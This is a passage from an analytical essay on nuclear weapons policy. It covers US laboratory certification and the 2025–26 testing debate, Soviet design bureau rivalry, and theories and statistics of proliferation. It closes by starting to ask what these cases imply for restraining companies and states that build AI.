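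Some people at the laboratories remained uneasy long after testing ended. In July 2015 Craig Leasure, the acting head of the weapons program at Los Alamos, asked in a laboratory magazine how long allies, enemies and American forces would trust the warheads on the basis of "indirect evidence". *Letter on National Lab's Recommendation to Resume Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Kimball, Blechman et al., 2015), which reprints his essay in full, called this "a virtual plea" for new tests. The essay is less direct. Leasure argued that tests had once shown the world that the warheads worked, and that the scientific reputation of Los Alamos now had to do so instead, which also made the laboratory indispensable. His concern was credibility, and he did not claim that the warheads might fail.

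### A president who wants to test

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended President Trump's October 2025 order to resume nuclear testing, saying it was responsible to make sure the weapons worked. But a few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests were "not nuclear explosions" and would check the other parts of a weapon (Losey 2025, in *Experts*).

In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, alleged that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hidden it by decoupling. The international test ban organisation said it had detected no explosion that day, and American intelligence agencies disagreed among themselves, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, a summary of a New York Times report. It quotes Terry Wallace, a former director of Los Alamos, who was surprised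 that DiNanno had made the claim without caveats.

DiNanno told senators in March that the Chinese tests had yields of hundreds of tons and put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

The laboratories had a better opportunity to argue for testing in 2026 than in 1993. The president wanted tests, senior officials were alleging that rivals had cheated, and people arguing for a resumption would have welcomed any doubt from a director. At the May hearing Senator Jack Reed said that the NNSA administrator and the laboratory directors had certified for 25 consecutive years that the country had no technical need to test. TASS, the Russian state news agency, quotes Wright as telling the committee that laboratory leaders and the head of Strategic Command, which controls American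 nuclear forces, had "again certified" the stockpile on the basis of non-explosive tests. But he added that the president might have "other reasons" for a nuclear test. *Wright* (Salem 2026), an American trade press report, gives the same account of his position.

Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada had asked Wright to promise that there would be no explosive test. Her state would get the work if testing resumed, but radiation has harmed some of its people. Nevada, like the laboratories, has also been compensated for the end of testing, with new facilities for non-explosive experiments now under construction at the test site.

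One explanation for the certification is that the laboratories' organisational stake has changed. They now have supercomputers, lasers and a growing budget without tests, and a director who called the warheads unreliable would be admitting that the program had failed. The mission is also changing in their favour. Wright told the committee that the NNSA was running seven warhead modernization programs at once. Its administrator, Brandon Williams, called stewardship a "tremendous success" while describing a new focus on production. In April he said in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams* (2026) that the agency's role was greater than at any time since the Manhattan Project.

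The case that the laboratories acted on sound judgement is at least as strong. An organisation that cared only about money would probably have found a reason to take the president's offer, since it could have had testing as well as stewardship. The technical evidence has also improved. When von Hippel wrote in 2019, the National Ignition Facility had never produced more fusion energy than its lasers put in. Wright reported that it had since done so several times, with a record of 8.6 megajoules in one shot.

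People outside the laboratories agreed too. Military Times' *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (2026) reports that Admiral Richard Correll, Trump's nominee for Strategic Command, supported the latest certification. He had no laboratory budget to protect, but he relied on the assessment of the departments that run the program, much as the Joint Chiefs had relied on the directors in 1978.

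Neither explanation can be ruled out, because in 2026 the laboratories' interests and the technical evidence favoured the same position. It would be easier to tell the explanations apart if stewardship funding were cut deeply, the warheads stayed the same, and the directors then began to express doubts about them. The arrival of new designs would also help. The three Los Alamos scientists who wrote to Carter in 1978 vouched only for weapons that nobody tried to improve, whereas Wright now wants to modernise the stockpile and "build some new capabilities". If the directors later ask to test a new warhead, they may have good technical grounds, but they will also have had an interest in creating the need for a test.

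By October 2026 the government had still not said clearly whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. On 30 September NNSA (2026) announced that it had set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. The scientists used a cavity about 1,000 feet down to imitate decoupling. Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) linked the experiment to the allegations about China. The weapons establishment was now working on the verification problem that it had once used as an argument against a ban. In November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin promised to discuss nuclear risks but announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'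 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Paying the losers

The American moratorium suggests that a government can win over an organisation that stands to lose from an agreement by giving it other work of similar size and prestige. The bargain has lasted more than thirty years under presidents of both parties, and in 2026 the pressure to resume testing came from outside the laboratories.

Conditions favoured this method, however. Congress and the president had already decided, so the laboratories could not hold out for tests. The laboratories' scientists could also turn to work close to what they already did, whereas a company whose only product was banned would find a substitute harder to come by. The payments have no natural end, and the directors can say they need more at each annual certification. Paying the laboratories also did not win over the senators who distrusted the treaty for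 other reasons.

The largest drawback of compensating the laboratories is that it preserves the ability to break the agreement. The government deliberately kept its weapons designers, its test site and its readiness to test, partly to reassure people who feared that other countries would cheat. Clinton's 1995 plan made a return to testing depend on the secretaries being unable to certify a warhead. But the treaty never entered into force, and a standing presidential directive still requires the Energy Department to stay ready for a full test. Trump was able to order tests even though nobody responsible for the warheads had reported a failure.

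## Did the Soviet arms industry behave the same way without private profit?

The American weapons laboratories lobbied without a profit motive. The Soviet Union allows a wider comparison because it built the same kinds of weapons as the United States, but the state owned the factories and no leader had to win a contested election. If private profit and the search for votes caused most of the rivalry and excess in American programs, Soviet programs should have had less of both.

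The comparison can show that some behaviour occurs without private profit. It is less good at showing how much profit adds, because the Soviet Union also differed in its secrecy and one-party rule.

### Who competed, and for what

State engineering organisations called design bureaus, each led by a chief designer, designed Soviet missiles. Factories under the industrial ministries built them, and the armed forces were officially the customer. A Military-Industrial Commission coordinated the ministries, and the party leadership made the largest decisions. In the 1980s American officials counted about 50 major design bureaus, with 150 to 200 weapons in development at any time.

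A chief designer could not own his bureau, but he had plenty to gain from a successful missile. An accepted design meant years of work for his engineers and a strong claim on the next order. Mikhail Yangel, who ran a bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, Ukraine, and Vladimir Chelomei, who ran one near Moscow, each became a Hero of Socialist Labour twice and a full member of the Academy of Sciences. They also wanted credit for their work. According to *Designations of Soviet and Russian Missiles and Spacecraft*, the chief designers of the 1960s abandoned a common numbering system to "trademark" their own missiles. Chelomei used UR, for "universal rocket", and Yangel skipped from R-16 to R-26 to R-36.

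Industrial managers had an incentive to fulfil the production plan rather than to make a profit. A CIA assessment found that this often made designers conservative, and that officials sometimes kept to a program's goals after the schedule had become clearly unrealistic. John Hines, a former US analyst of Soviet forces, interviewed retired Soviet officials from 1989 onwards. According to his *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), the industrialists wanted above all to deliver as many weapons as possible, using "safe" technology that would not interrupt production. The General Staff wanted more advanced weapons that suited its war plans.

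Similar quarrels broke out over projects that were not weapons. Valentin Glushko's bureau had a virtual monopoly on rocket engines, and in the early 1960s he fell out with Sergei Korolev, the chief designer of the Soviet Moon rocket, over which propellant the rocket should use, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *UR-700 rocket*.

### Yangel against Chelomei

In September 1964, at the Baikonur test site, Nikita Khrushchev watched launches of two competing missiles, Chelomei's UR-200 and Yangel's R-36. He cancelled the UR-200, although his son Sergei worked for Chelomei. Weeks later his colleagues removed him from power. Chelomei's bureau survived because its smaller UR-100 became the most numerous Soviet intercontinental missile. By 1970 it made up 982 of the Soviet Union's roughly 1,250 modern ICBMs.

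Those figures come from Podvig (2008), *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, a study based on the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the party's Central Committee on the arms industry from 1974 to 1990. Podvig describes a dispute in the late 1960s and early 1970s that participants called the "small civil war". Most Soviet missiles stood in silos that could hardly survive an attack, so the missiles were useful mainly for striking first. The leadership had to choose between keeping such a force and paying for one that could retaliate.

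Marshal Andrei Grechko, the defence minister, resisted a change of strategy. Dmitri Ustinov, who supervised the arms industry for the party, and Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy of Sciences, opposed him and argued for missiles that could survive an attack. Histories of the dispute usually place Chelomei on Grechko's side and Yangel on Ustinov's. Keldysh and Ustinov won the argument, and the leadership decided to put missiles with several independently aimed warheads in stronger silos.

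It then approved three of them at about the same time.

| Missile (NATO name) | Design bureau | Development began | Silos | In service in 1985 (improved versions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R-36M (SS-18) | Yangel | 1969 | Converted R-36 silos | 308 |
| MR UR-100 (SS-17) | Yangel | 1970 | Converted UR-100 silos | 140 |
| UR-100N (SS-19) | Chelomei | 1970 | New construction | 360 |

The R-36M was a much heavier missile with a separate role. The other two both replaced Chelomei's UR-100, and Yangel's bureau had designed one of them to fit Chelomei's silos. Podvig concludes that the leadership chose these three systems largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to limit the cost of converting silos. Cost does not explain the outcome very well, since the missile that needed new silos ended up in more than twice as many as the one that could use old ones. But it carried six warheads rather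 than four, so the Soviets may have thought the construction worth the cost.

Developing two similar missiles makes sense because one might fail. The United States developed both Atlas and Titan in the 1950s for that reason. But the risk of failure is a weaker reason to keep two similar missiles in service for nearly twenty years, as the Soviet Union did. In the 1970s the United States, which used private contractors, deployed one new land-based missile with independently aimed warheads, the Minuteman III. It also put many more of its warheads on submarines, so the two countries' needs were not identical.

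Leonid Brezhnev's leadership may explain why the contest of 1964 had a winner and the next one did not. He had no voters to satisfy, but he depended on colleagues who had recently overthrown his predecessor. In Hines's account, they accepted him because he was indecisive and almost obsessed with consensus. Hines also says that Brezhnev's health collapsed and left the arms industry in control, but that happened in the mid-1970s, too late to explain decisions made in 1969 and 1970. Favouritism also explains little. Brezhnev had once run the party in Dnepropetrovsk, where Yangel worked, yet Chelomei got a missile too.

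### What the officials said

The testimony that Hines collected, summarised in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), is more critical of the industry than Podvig's documents. Former officials said that industry delivered more weapons than the armed services had requested, and built some that the operational military did not want. Design bureaus ran an "internal arms race", producing several ICBMs for the same missions. When some officials called for fewer missiles, the industry objected that this would cause unemployment, an argument that US senators from missile states also make. General Makhmut Gareev later said that when Ustinov became defence minister in 1976, the armed forces had "been taken over by the enemy".

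Gareev was a soldier blaming industrialists, so his account is not neutral. The interviewers recorded some conversations and relied on notes or memory for others. Kataev, whose papers Podvig used, also helped Hines arrange interviews and sat in on at least one, so the documents and the testimony are not fully independent. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon office that commissioned the research, was not persuaded that industry had determined the size of the Soviet force.

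Some of the same witnesses also gave security reasons. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said in an interview for *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995) that until the mid-1980s he firmly believed the United States was willing and able to strike first. That fear explains well the systems he worked on, which could launch missiles within minutes of a warning. Fear also affected how many missiles the Soviet Union wanted. General Andrian Danilevich of the General Staff said it sought more ICBMs because it believed the Americans were trying to keep their lead. Fear less easily explains why the Soviet Union needed both the SS-17 and the SS-19.

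### Where new weapons came from

Both countries had rival organisations that wanted orders, but the Soviet ones had less power to start new projects. In *Innovation and the Arms Race*, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista compares how the two countries developed nuclear weapons, using designers' memoirs, declassified intelligence and Khrushchev's taped recollections. He argues that American innovation came "from the bottom", when military officers or researchers in companies or government promoted an idea until it won support, while Soviet innovation came "from the top", in response to foreign developments.

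The reason was partly organisational. *How technology fuels the arms race* explains that Soviet military research was secretive and compartmentalised, which discouraged invention. But once the leaders decided to counter an American weapon, they could concentrate resources and mass-produce a response.

Multiple warheads fit Evangelista's pattern. The Soviet Union deployed its first equivalent of the Minuteman III in 1974, four years after the American missile, following a decision at the highest level. The first intercontinental missile fits less well, since the Soviets tested theirs before the Americans did. It still fits if the Soviet missile was a response to American bombers, which could already reach Soviet cities from bases abroad.

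If he is right, the action-reaction pattern was lopsided. American programs often began with people promoting an idea, who were helped by the foreign threat to win support for it, while Soviet programs more often began as responses to a real American weapon. American restraint might therefore have delayed some kinds of Soviet weapon.

Hines seems to contradict this, because he found Soviet force building "relatively unresponsive" to American actions. The two findings are compatible if Evangelista's applies to which weapons the Soviets began and Hines's to how many they built. Soviet planners decided around 1970 to have 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads by the early 1980s and then stop. They kept to that total while changing the missiles that would carry the warheads. American intelligence, which expected steady growth, predicted in the early 1980s that the Soviets would have about 10,000 by 1988.

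Part of this evidence supports critics of the action-reaction theory. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) objects that the theory portrays America's opponents as "benign cogs" who would stop building if the United States did. A program that ran on industrial momentum would probably not have stopped because of an American pause. But the same documents are evidence against the more alarming American view of the 1970s, that the Soviets were building a force to fight and win a nuclear war. Podvig found that the Soviets put far more effort into surviving an attack than into destroying American silos.

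American officials overestimated the accuracy of the improved Soviet missiles. They thought half the warheads would land within 220 to 280 metres of the target. Soviet planners, who had the test results, put the distance at 350 to 400 metres, a large difference against a hardened silo. American intelligence had credited the Soviet force with an ability to destroy Minuteman silos that, by Podvig's calculation, it barely reached a decade later, by 1991. Fear of this supposed capability helped to win support for the MX missile, the Trident II and President Reagan's missile defence program. A compromise between Soviet design bureaus had thus added to the threat the United States was reacting to.

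### Sakharov and Khrushchev

The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, began to worry about fallout in 1957, when his superiors asked him for an article denouncing the American "clean" bomb. He calculated that even a one-megaton clean bomb would kill about 6,600 people over 8,000 years through radioactive carbon.

In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin that the Soviet Union would resume testing. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, Sakharov was the only person to object openly. He argued that new tests would yield little technically and would damage international security. Khrushchev was furious. In the version on Sakharov.space, he said "I'd be a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov obeyed and worked on the tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, on 30 October.

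Khrushchev defended the decision on security grounds. In September he told the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that he could not be irresponsible about his people's fate when nobody knew how the arms race would turn out, according to the Soviet *Memorandum of Conversation*. He also said the largest test would be 20 megatons. The October bomb was about 50 megatons, too large to be a practical weapon, so it is better explained as a display of power than by military need.

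Khrushchev chose to hold the 1961 tests, but a test in September 1962 seems to have had more to do with the weapons establishment. Sakharov thought it technically unnecessary, and later described it as a near-duplicate held because the country had two competing weapons institutes. He tried desperately to stop it and failed. Until then he could suppose that Soviet leaders knew things about foreign policy that he did not, but this dispute was technical and domestic, and he understood it as well as anyone. The United States also had two rival weapons laboratories, Los Alamos and Livermore.

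Sakharov had more success in 1963, when he urged the leadership to accept the American proposal for a limited ban. In July 1968, after his essay on peace and intellectual freedom reached the West, the authorities removed him from secret work. Critics inside Livermore, such as DeWitt and Kidder, kept their jobs.

### Gorbachev's pause

Unlike Khrushchev's decision, Mikhail Gorbachev's moratorium of August 1985 came from a leader who wanted to stop testing. The weapons institutes and the armed forces had good reasons to want tests. In the late 1970s they had used nuclear explosions to find out whether Soviet missiles and their electronics would survive an attack, and the results led to an expensive redesign. That work was largely complete by 1985–86, which may have made a pause easier to accept.

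By most accounts, military and weapons officials pressed Gorbachev to resume testing as the United States continued its own tests. The evidence for this is mostly recollection, and it is thinner than the evidence about 1961. He extended the moratorium several times, and Soviet tests began again in February 1987, soon after the first American test of that year. The officials' pressure and the American refusal to stop both gave Gorbachev reason to resume, so the end of the moratorium cannot show which mattered more. Its length is more informative, because a determined leader held off the Soviet weapons establishment for eighteen months without any concession from Washington.

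### What private ownership adds

Khrushchev claims in *Khrushchev Remembers* (1974) that he and Eisenhower discussed this problem during his 1959 visit to the United States. Eisenhower said that when he refused his generals money for a program, they would tell him the Soviets were already funding one like it, and he would give in. Khrushchev replied that his own generals did the same to him, citing the Americans.

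The story rests on Khrushchev's memory. According to TIME, which published extracts, the book came from tapes he recorded in the last years of his life, after he lost power, and one of the magazine's correspondents translated and edited them. A retired leader also has reason to remember himself as reluctant. But the behaviour he described matches what American records of the Minuteman dispute show, and his version includes no contractors.

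Much of what critics blame on private profit also happened in the Soviet arms industry without it. Design bureaus competed for orders, the leadership kept the losing bureaus in business, and factories went on making old models, which managers defended by pointing to jobs. Any organisation that depends on weapons orders has a reason to want more of them, whether they bring dividends or a larger staff.

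Private ownership lets arms companies spend their own money on politics. Northrop Grumman can pay lobbyists and give to a senator's campaign, whereas Chelomei needed a patron in the party. Private companies can also turn down military work. Boeing could withdraw from the competition for Sentinel and sell airliners instead, while Yangel's bureau depended on the state for all its work.

State ownership would not necessarily make the arms industry easier to control. American politicians could publicly cut the MX and cancel the B-1, while Soviet generals complained that they could not even refuse weapons they had not requested. That difference probably comes from elections and an independent legislature, and has little to do with who owned the factories. France would be a better test of ownership, since it held competitive elections and its government owned the main company that built its nuclear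 missiles.

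## How much does security still explain?

Soviet design bureaus competed for orders even though they had no private owners. But both superpowers also feared each other, so the behaviour of their arms industries does not show that fear was unimportant. Since Sagan's 1996 article, defenders of the security model have improved on the version he criticised.

The old version of the security explanation predicted too many nuclear states. If a serious threat were enough, South Korea, Taiwan, West Germany and Saddam Hussein's Iraq should all have built the bomb. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and more than a dozen others had programs with a military side but stopped before they had a weapon.

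### Wanting the bomb and being able to finish it

Two Yale political scientists, Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, kept fear as the motive but added the enemies and allies that can interfere with a nuclear program. They argue that a state acquires the bomb only if it meets two conditions:

- It has to be willing. The security benefit of the bomb (B) must be greater than the cost of the program (C).
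- It has to have the opportunity. An enemy may attack before the bomb is ready, and will do so if a preventive war costs it less than living with the new weapon. So the cost of that war to the enemy (W) must be greater than the enemy's loss if it lets the program finish (L).

A state builds nuclear weapons when the benefit exceeds the cost of building them and when a preventive war would hurt its enemies more than its bomb would. Military weakness makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder, because a weak state gains more from a bomb but its enemies can attack it with fewer losses. The states that most need nuclear weapons are therefore the easiest to stop. The Soviet Union of the late 1940s met both conditions, because the American monopoly threatened it and it was strong enough to inflict heavy losses in a preventive war. Iraq was threatened too, but its enemies bombed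 it, imposed sanctions and finally invaded.

A state with a reliable, powerful ally has little reason to want its own bomb. But a powerful ally also discourages attacks on the state's nuclear program. A state is therefore most likely to build a bomb when its ally is too unreliable to remove the motive but close enough to discourage an attack. Debs and Monteiro think Pakistan was in this position in the 1980s, when it had some American protection but doubted that it would last.

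The theory also predicts which methods will stop an ally from building the bomb. Threatening to abandon a weak ally should work, as it did with Taiwan, because the ally could not safely finish the bomb alone. A strong ally could finish it alone, so its protector has to offer more protection instead.

This helps the security model better explain why France and West Germany differed, though they faced the same Soviet army. The prospect of a German bomb alarmed Moscow and West Germany's European allies so much that Washington, fearing it would be dragged into a war, put heavy pressure on Bonn. The French program provoked a much weaker Soviet reaction, and both superpowers accepted it.

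Debs and Monteiro find that every state that acquired nuclear weapons saw its surroundings as highly threatening, and that every relatively weak state that did so had a great-power ally. They also judged Iran too weak to acquire nuclear weapons without being attacked. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, which fits that judgement.

### The domestic cases again

Debs and Monteiro also explain the countries that other scholars had credited to domestic politics or prestige.

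| Country | Earlier explanation | Debs and Monteiro's explanation | What remains unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | Trade coalitions and the navy's preferences | It had the technology and wanted prestige, but faced no serious threat | Why it kept the option open for so long |
| India | Scientists and the prime minister's office | It feared China and could not rely on Soviet protection | The ten-year wait after China's test |
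| South Africa | Mining and nuclear scientists | Pro-Soviet governments came to power nearby, and American support became unreliable | Why the work began in 1971 |
| France | Loss of rank | It wanted a freer foreign policy and had broader aims than NATO's | Whether freedom of action was a security need or a matter of pride |

Debs and Monteiro's theory is about which states acquire nuclear weapons, and they say explicitly that they are not trying to explain mere pursuit. The Indian and South African gaps are therefore less damaging than they look. In South Africa, scientists may have started the project and a foreign threat may have led the government to finish it.

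A stronger objection to the theory is that its main terms can be stretched to fit different cases. Debs and Monteiro allow an ally to want the bomb for "secondary security goals" that its protector does not share. They explain France this way, but a government that wants prestige can nearly always describe its aim as freedom to pursue its own goals. Relative strength is also hard to judge without knowing the outcome. North Korea was isolated and poor, yet they count it as able to deter an attack because it could do great damage to South Korea with conventional weapons. Iraq and Iran could also damage their neighbours, but Debs and Monteiro count both as weak. The difference may well be real, since Seoul is unusually exposed, but a critic could suspect that they count North Korea as strong because it succeeded in getting the bomb.

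Some of the testimony is also weaker evidence than it seems. Debs and Monteiro open their book with two quotations. Brazil's navy minister, Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, said that building a bomb would be "stupid" because "we have no threats". But the navy wanted reactors for submarines and had its own reasons to oppose a bomb. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said in 1974 that Pakistan would not risk its economy on a nuclear program if it were satisfied with its conventional arms. But he had started the weapons program two years earlier, so he may have been asking for conventional arms rather than explaining his policy.

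### Does security shape the domestic argument?

Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, defends the security model differently. He accepts that officials fight over nuclear policy and that norms affect it, but argues that foreign dangers influence who wins. For example, he cites evidence that India's prime minister Shastri asked the superpowers for nuclear guarantees after China's test, and that Beijing threatened to open a second front during India's 1965 war with Pakistan. Such dangers would have helped the pro-bomb scientists.

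His strongest example is Iran. The Shah had started a nuclear program in 1974. When Ayatollah Khomeini came to power in 1979, he froze reactor contracts with German and French companies, cancelled a fuel agreement, and cut the nuclear agency's staff and research. He regarded nuclear weapons as contrary to Islam and to the idea of a just war. Others in the leadership disagreed. Ayatollah Mohammad Beheshti, who headed the judiciary, told his aides three months after the revolution that Iran needed the bomb despite the cost.

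Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980 and was using chemical weapons by 1984, while the great powers continued to support it. Iran resumed its nuclear work in 1984. A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment program, visited Iran in 1986 and 1987 and sold it blueprints and 400 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In October 1988 Iran's speaker of parliament, Rafsanjani, told the Revolutionary Guard that moral teachings were "not very effective when war reaches a serious position".

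The sequence supports Farago, though some steps are weaker evidence than others. Iran's 1984 request that a German company complete a power station at Bushehr does not prove that it wanted a bomb. The purchase from Khan is more suspicious. Rafsanjani's remarks came four years after the work resumed, and the war could have been his justification as well as his reason.

Farago's other main case is North Korea's 1994 agreement to freeze its nuclear program. Kim Jong-il made the deal despite opposition from the army, which Farago calls perhaps the country's most influential bureaucratic body. If the army's organisational interests had decided the matter, there would have been no freeze. But part of the evidence of opposition comes from the North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok-ju, who cited the army's opposition to get better terms. The army may have been less hostile than he claimed. North Korea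 also secretly resumed weapons work within a few years by enriching uranium.

Farago explains North Korea's freeze by security, treating the survival of the Kim regime as a security goal. But the danger was economic collapse, as the country had lost Soviet and Chinese support and famine followed. He likewise suggests that de Klerk had a "security imperative" to keep South Africa's bombs from untrustworthy groups as apartheid ended, but those groups were de Klerk's domestic opponents. If security includes a ruler's hold on power and his fear of the next government, it also includes much of what Sagan meant by domestic politics.

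People who want a bomb for their own reasons still usually need a believable foreign threat to persuade others, and Khomeini's critics found it easier to win the argument once Iraq posed one. But officials also help shape which threats their leaders believe in.

South Korea shows that public opinion does not always restrain a democracy. In an April 2023 poll, more than 56 percent of South Koreans favoured having their own nuclear weapons. In a November 2022 poll, 54 percent thought the United States would be deterred from a nuclear response to an attack on South Korea if North Korea could strike American territory in return. Washington responded with more protection, including a joint group on nuclear planning and a visit by a missile submarine. Debs and Monteiro would recommend the same for a fairly strong ally. In responding this way, Washington also treated the public's demand as a sign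 of fear rather than pride, and the polls give some support to that view.

### What the statistics can show

Scholars writing case studies may have picked countries that fit their arguments. Statistical studies cover many countries, most of which never wanted a bomb, to find which characteristics were associated with nuclear programs.

Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set with three stages of proliferation: exploring the option, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one. They used hazard models, which estimate how much a characteristic changes a country's chance of taking the next step in a given year if it has not already done so. They found proliferation more likely among countries that faced external threats, had no great-power guarantee and were more economically developed. It was also more likely among countries that were less integrated in the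 world economy, as Solingen's theory predicts.

In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke distinguished between having a nuclear weapons program and having the weapons. They found that security concerns and technical capacity helped to predict programs, and judged that claims about the influence of domestic politics were "much exaggerated". *Making it Personal*, a 2012 working paper by Way and Weeks, reported that study after study had found little or no effect of regime type on the decision to pursue nuclear weapons.

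That result is less damaging to the domestic politics model than it sounds, because regime type mostly means whether a country is a democracy, and the coalitions in Sagan's model can form under any kind of government. Bhabha lobbied in a democracy, while South Africa's scientists worked for a government elected by a white minority. A data set cannot be used to test whether nuclear scientists mattered unless it measures their influence.

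Way and Weeks argued that earlier studies had also compared the wrong groups, because lumping all dictatorships together hides the difference between rule by a party and rule by one man who controls everything. In their published article (2014), they argue that personal rulers are especially likely to see the bomb as protection for their own regime and face fewer colleagues who could stop them. They found such rulers substantially more likely to pursue nuclear weapons than other governments. In this domestic explanation, fear is still the motive, but the ruler fears for himself as well as for the country.

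Debs and Monteiro reply that pursuing nuclear weapons is different from acquiring them. Iraq under Saddam Hussein and Libya under Muammar Gaddafi both pursued the bomb and never got it. Hymans, whose earlier work dealt with proud and fearful leaders, has since argued that badly managed projects can go on for decades without success. If he is right, personal rule may lead to more attempts to build the bomb but fewer successes. Other researchers have argued that leaders who once took part in a rebellion are more likely to seek nuclear weapons because they value independence and distrust allies. On this account too, a leader's history affects how he sees a threat.

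The size of these effects is easy to misread because countries so rarely acquire the bomb. Suppose a study follows 150 countries for 50 years and ten of them acquire it. That is ten acquisitions in 7,500 yearly observations, or an average chance of 1 in 750 per year. A characteristic that triples the risk, which would be an impressive result, raises the chance to 1 in 250. In any given year, nearly every country with that characteristic would still not acquire the bomb.

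It is also hard to separate several causes with only ten cases. Moving one country's date can change a result, and the dates are in dispute. Alexander Montgomery and Scott Sagan criticised the statistical literature on this ground in 2009. Statistical tests treat each chosen date as certain. The conflicting dates for South Africa, for example, fall on both sides of the Cuban arrival in Angola. Debs and Monteiro's data place Pakistan's acquisition in 1990, but they class it as a post-Cold War case because Pakistan first tested in 1998. India could count as nuclear from 1974 or from the 1990s, when it had different leaders and alliances.

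A 2015 study tested 31 variables that earlier work had called significant. It re-estimated each effect with many combinations of other variables to see whether it held, checked how well models fitted to part of the data predicted the rest, and used random forests, which combine many decision trees built from random samples. Most of the variables did not strongly explain past proliferation, and even fewer improved predictions. These results count against confident statistical claims that security explains proliferation as much as against claims for other causes.

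Research on alliances has also produced mixed findings. One study in Debs and Monteiro's review found that stationing American troops in an ally's territory had no effect on the ally's nuclear status. But in the 1970s, fear of American troop withdrawals was a major reason why South Korea, under Park Chung-hee, wanted a bomb. Debs and Monteiro's theory offers a possible explanation. If having an ally reduces a state's desire for a bomb but also makes it safer to build one, the average effect could be close to zero even though both effects are large. Washington may also send more troops to the allies it worries about, which would hide the troops' benefit.

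Together, the statistics support the claim that threats and missing guarantees matter, but they cannot show that domestic interests don't.

### Did the superpowers' budgets respond to each other?

Debs and Monteiro limit their theory to first acquisition, so it does not explain why the superpowers built thousands of weapons. For that, researchers turned to spending. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had described an arms race with equations in which each country's spending rises with its rival's and falls with the burden of its own. A simple version for yearly budgets is:

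x(t) = c + m·x(t−1) + k·y(t−1)

Here x is one country's spending and y is its rival's. The number m measures how closely this year's budget follows last year's, and k measures the response to the rival. If action-reaction drives the race, k should be clearly above zero. If agencies simply defend what they already have, m should be high and k close to zero.

Researchers who fitted equations of this kind to American and Soviet budgets usually found that a country's own previous budget predicted the next one well and that the rival's added little, or they got results that changed with the period and the method. But a small yearly response to the rival can add up to a large one, so these findings don't establish that domestic momentum drove spending. Suppose m is 0.9 and k is only 0.05. If the rival permanently raises its spending by $1 billion, the first year's response is $50 million. Each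 later budget builds on the one before, and the response eventually approaches $500 million a year. If m is really 0.95, it approaches $1 billion, so a small error in measuring momentum doubles the estimated reaction.

The data were also poor. There are only about forty yearly observations for the whole Cold War, and the American and Soviet budgets both mostly grew, so they would correlate even if neither government was responding to the other. Moscow did not publish honest figures, so researchers had to rely on Western estimates. Defence budgets also pay for soldiers, ships and wars such as Vietnam, so a change in nuclear policy can be too small to show up in the total. Finally, McNamara planned against what the Soviets might build years later, so his budgets would not follow what they were actually spending.

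Weapon counts and dated decisions are more useful than total spending. In the Soviet case, they showed little response in the planned number of warheads but a clear response in the adoption of multiple warheads, a difference that spending cannot show.

### Threat for the first bomb, interests for the rest?

Sagan attributes to realists a compromise in which threats decide whether a state builds nuclear weapons and domestic interests shape its arsenal. This fits the Soviet Union well. The American monopoly gave Stalin a strong reason to want a bomb, and it is hard to imagine any Soviet government choosing to go without one. Two decades later, the choice to deploy both Yangel's SS-17 and Chelomei's SS-19 owed more to the rivalry between their design bureaus than to any difference between the American targets.

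Even in the Soviet case, security cannot be fully separated from domestic interests and prestige, because fear of an American lead affected the rough size of the force, and Moscow followed Washington in adopting multiple warheads.

Iran is a harder case for the compromise, because domestic beliefs affected whether to arm at all. In 1979 both superpowers were hostile to the new government and tension with Iraq was rising. Beheshti concluded that Iran needed nuclear weapons, but Khomeini, facing the same dangers, cut the program. Work resumed only about four years after Iraq invaded. The war explains the reversal better than any domestic change does, but an observer in 1979 could not have predicted from the threat alone which ayatollah would prevail.

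A more accurate compromise would be that threats strongly influence which states seriously want a bomb, while enemies and allies strongly influence which of those states can finish one. Leaders and organisations have most influence over when a program advances, whether a threatened state uses its chance to build a bomb, and how far an arsenal grows beyond what its original purpose required.

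## What does this imply for comparing states and companies that break AI restraint?

People who want limits on artificial intelligence often look back to nuclear arms control, and they soon meet a difference. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. One tempting answer is that states break agreements because they are afraid and companies break them because they want money, so each needs its own remedy. The argument has four parts:

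1. States defect for security.
2. Only verified reciprocity therefore holds them. Each state keeps its promise for as long as it can check that its rivals are keeping theirs.
3. Companies defect for profit.
4. Fines or payments therefore hold them. A government can make cheating cost more than it earns, or pay a company for what it gives up.

The remedies follow from the motives only if each actor has a single motive, but most of the states and organisations in nuclear history had several.

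### Does fear explain why states break agreements?

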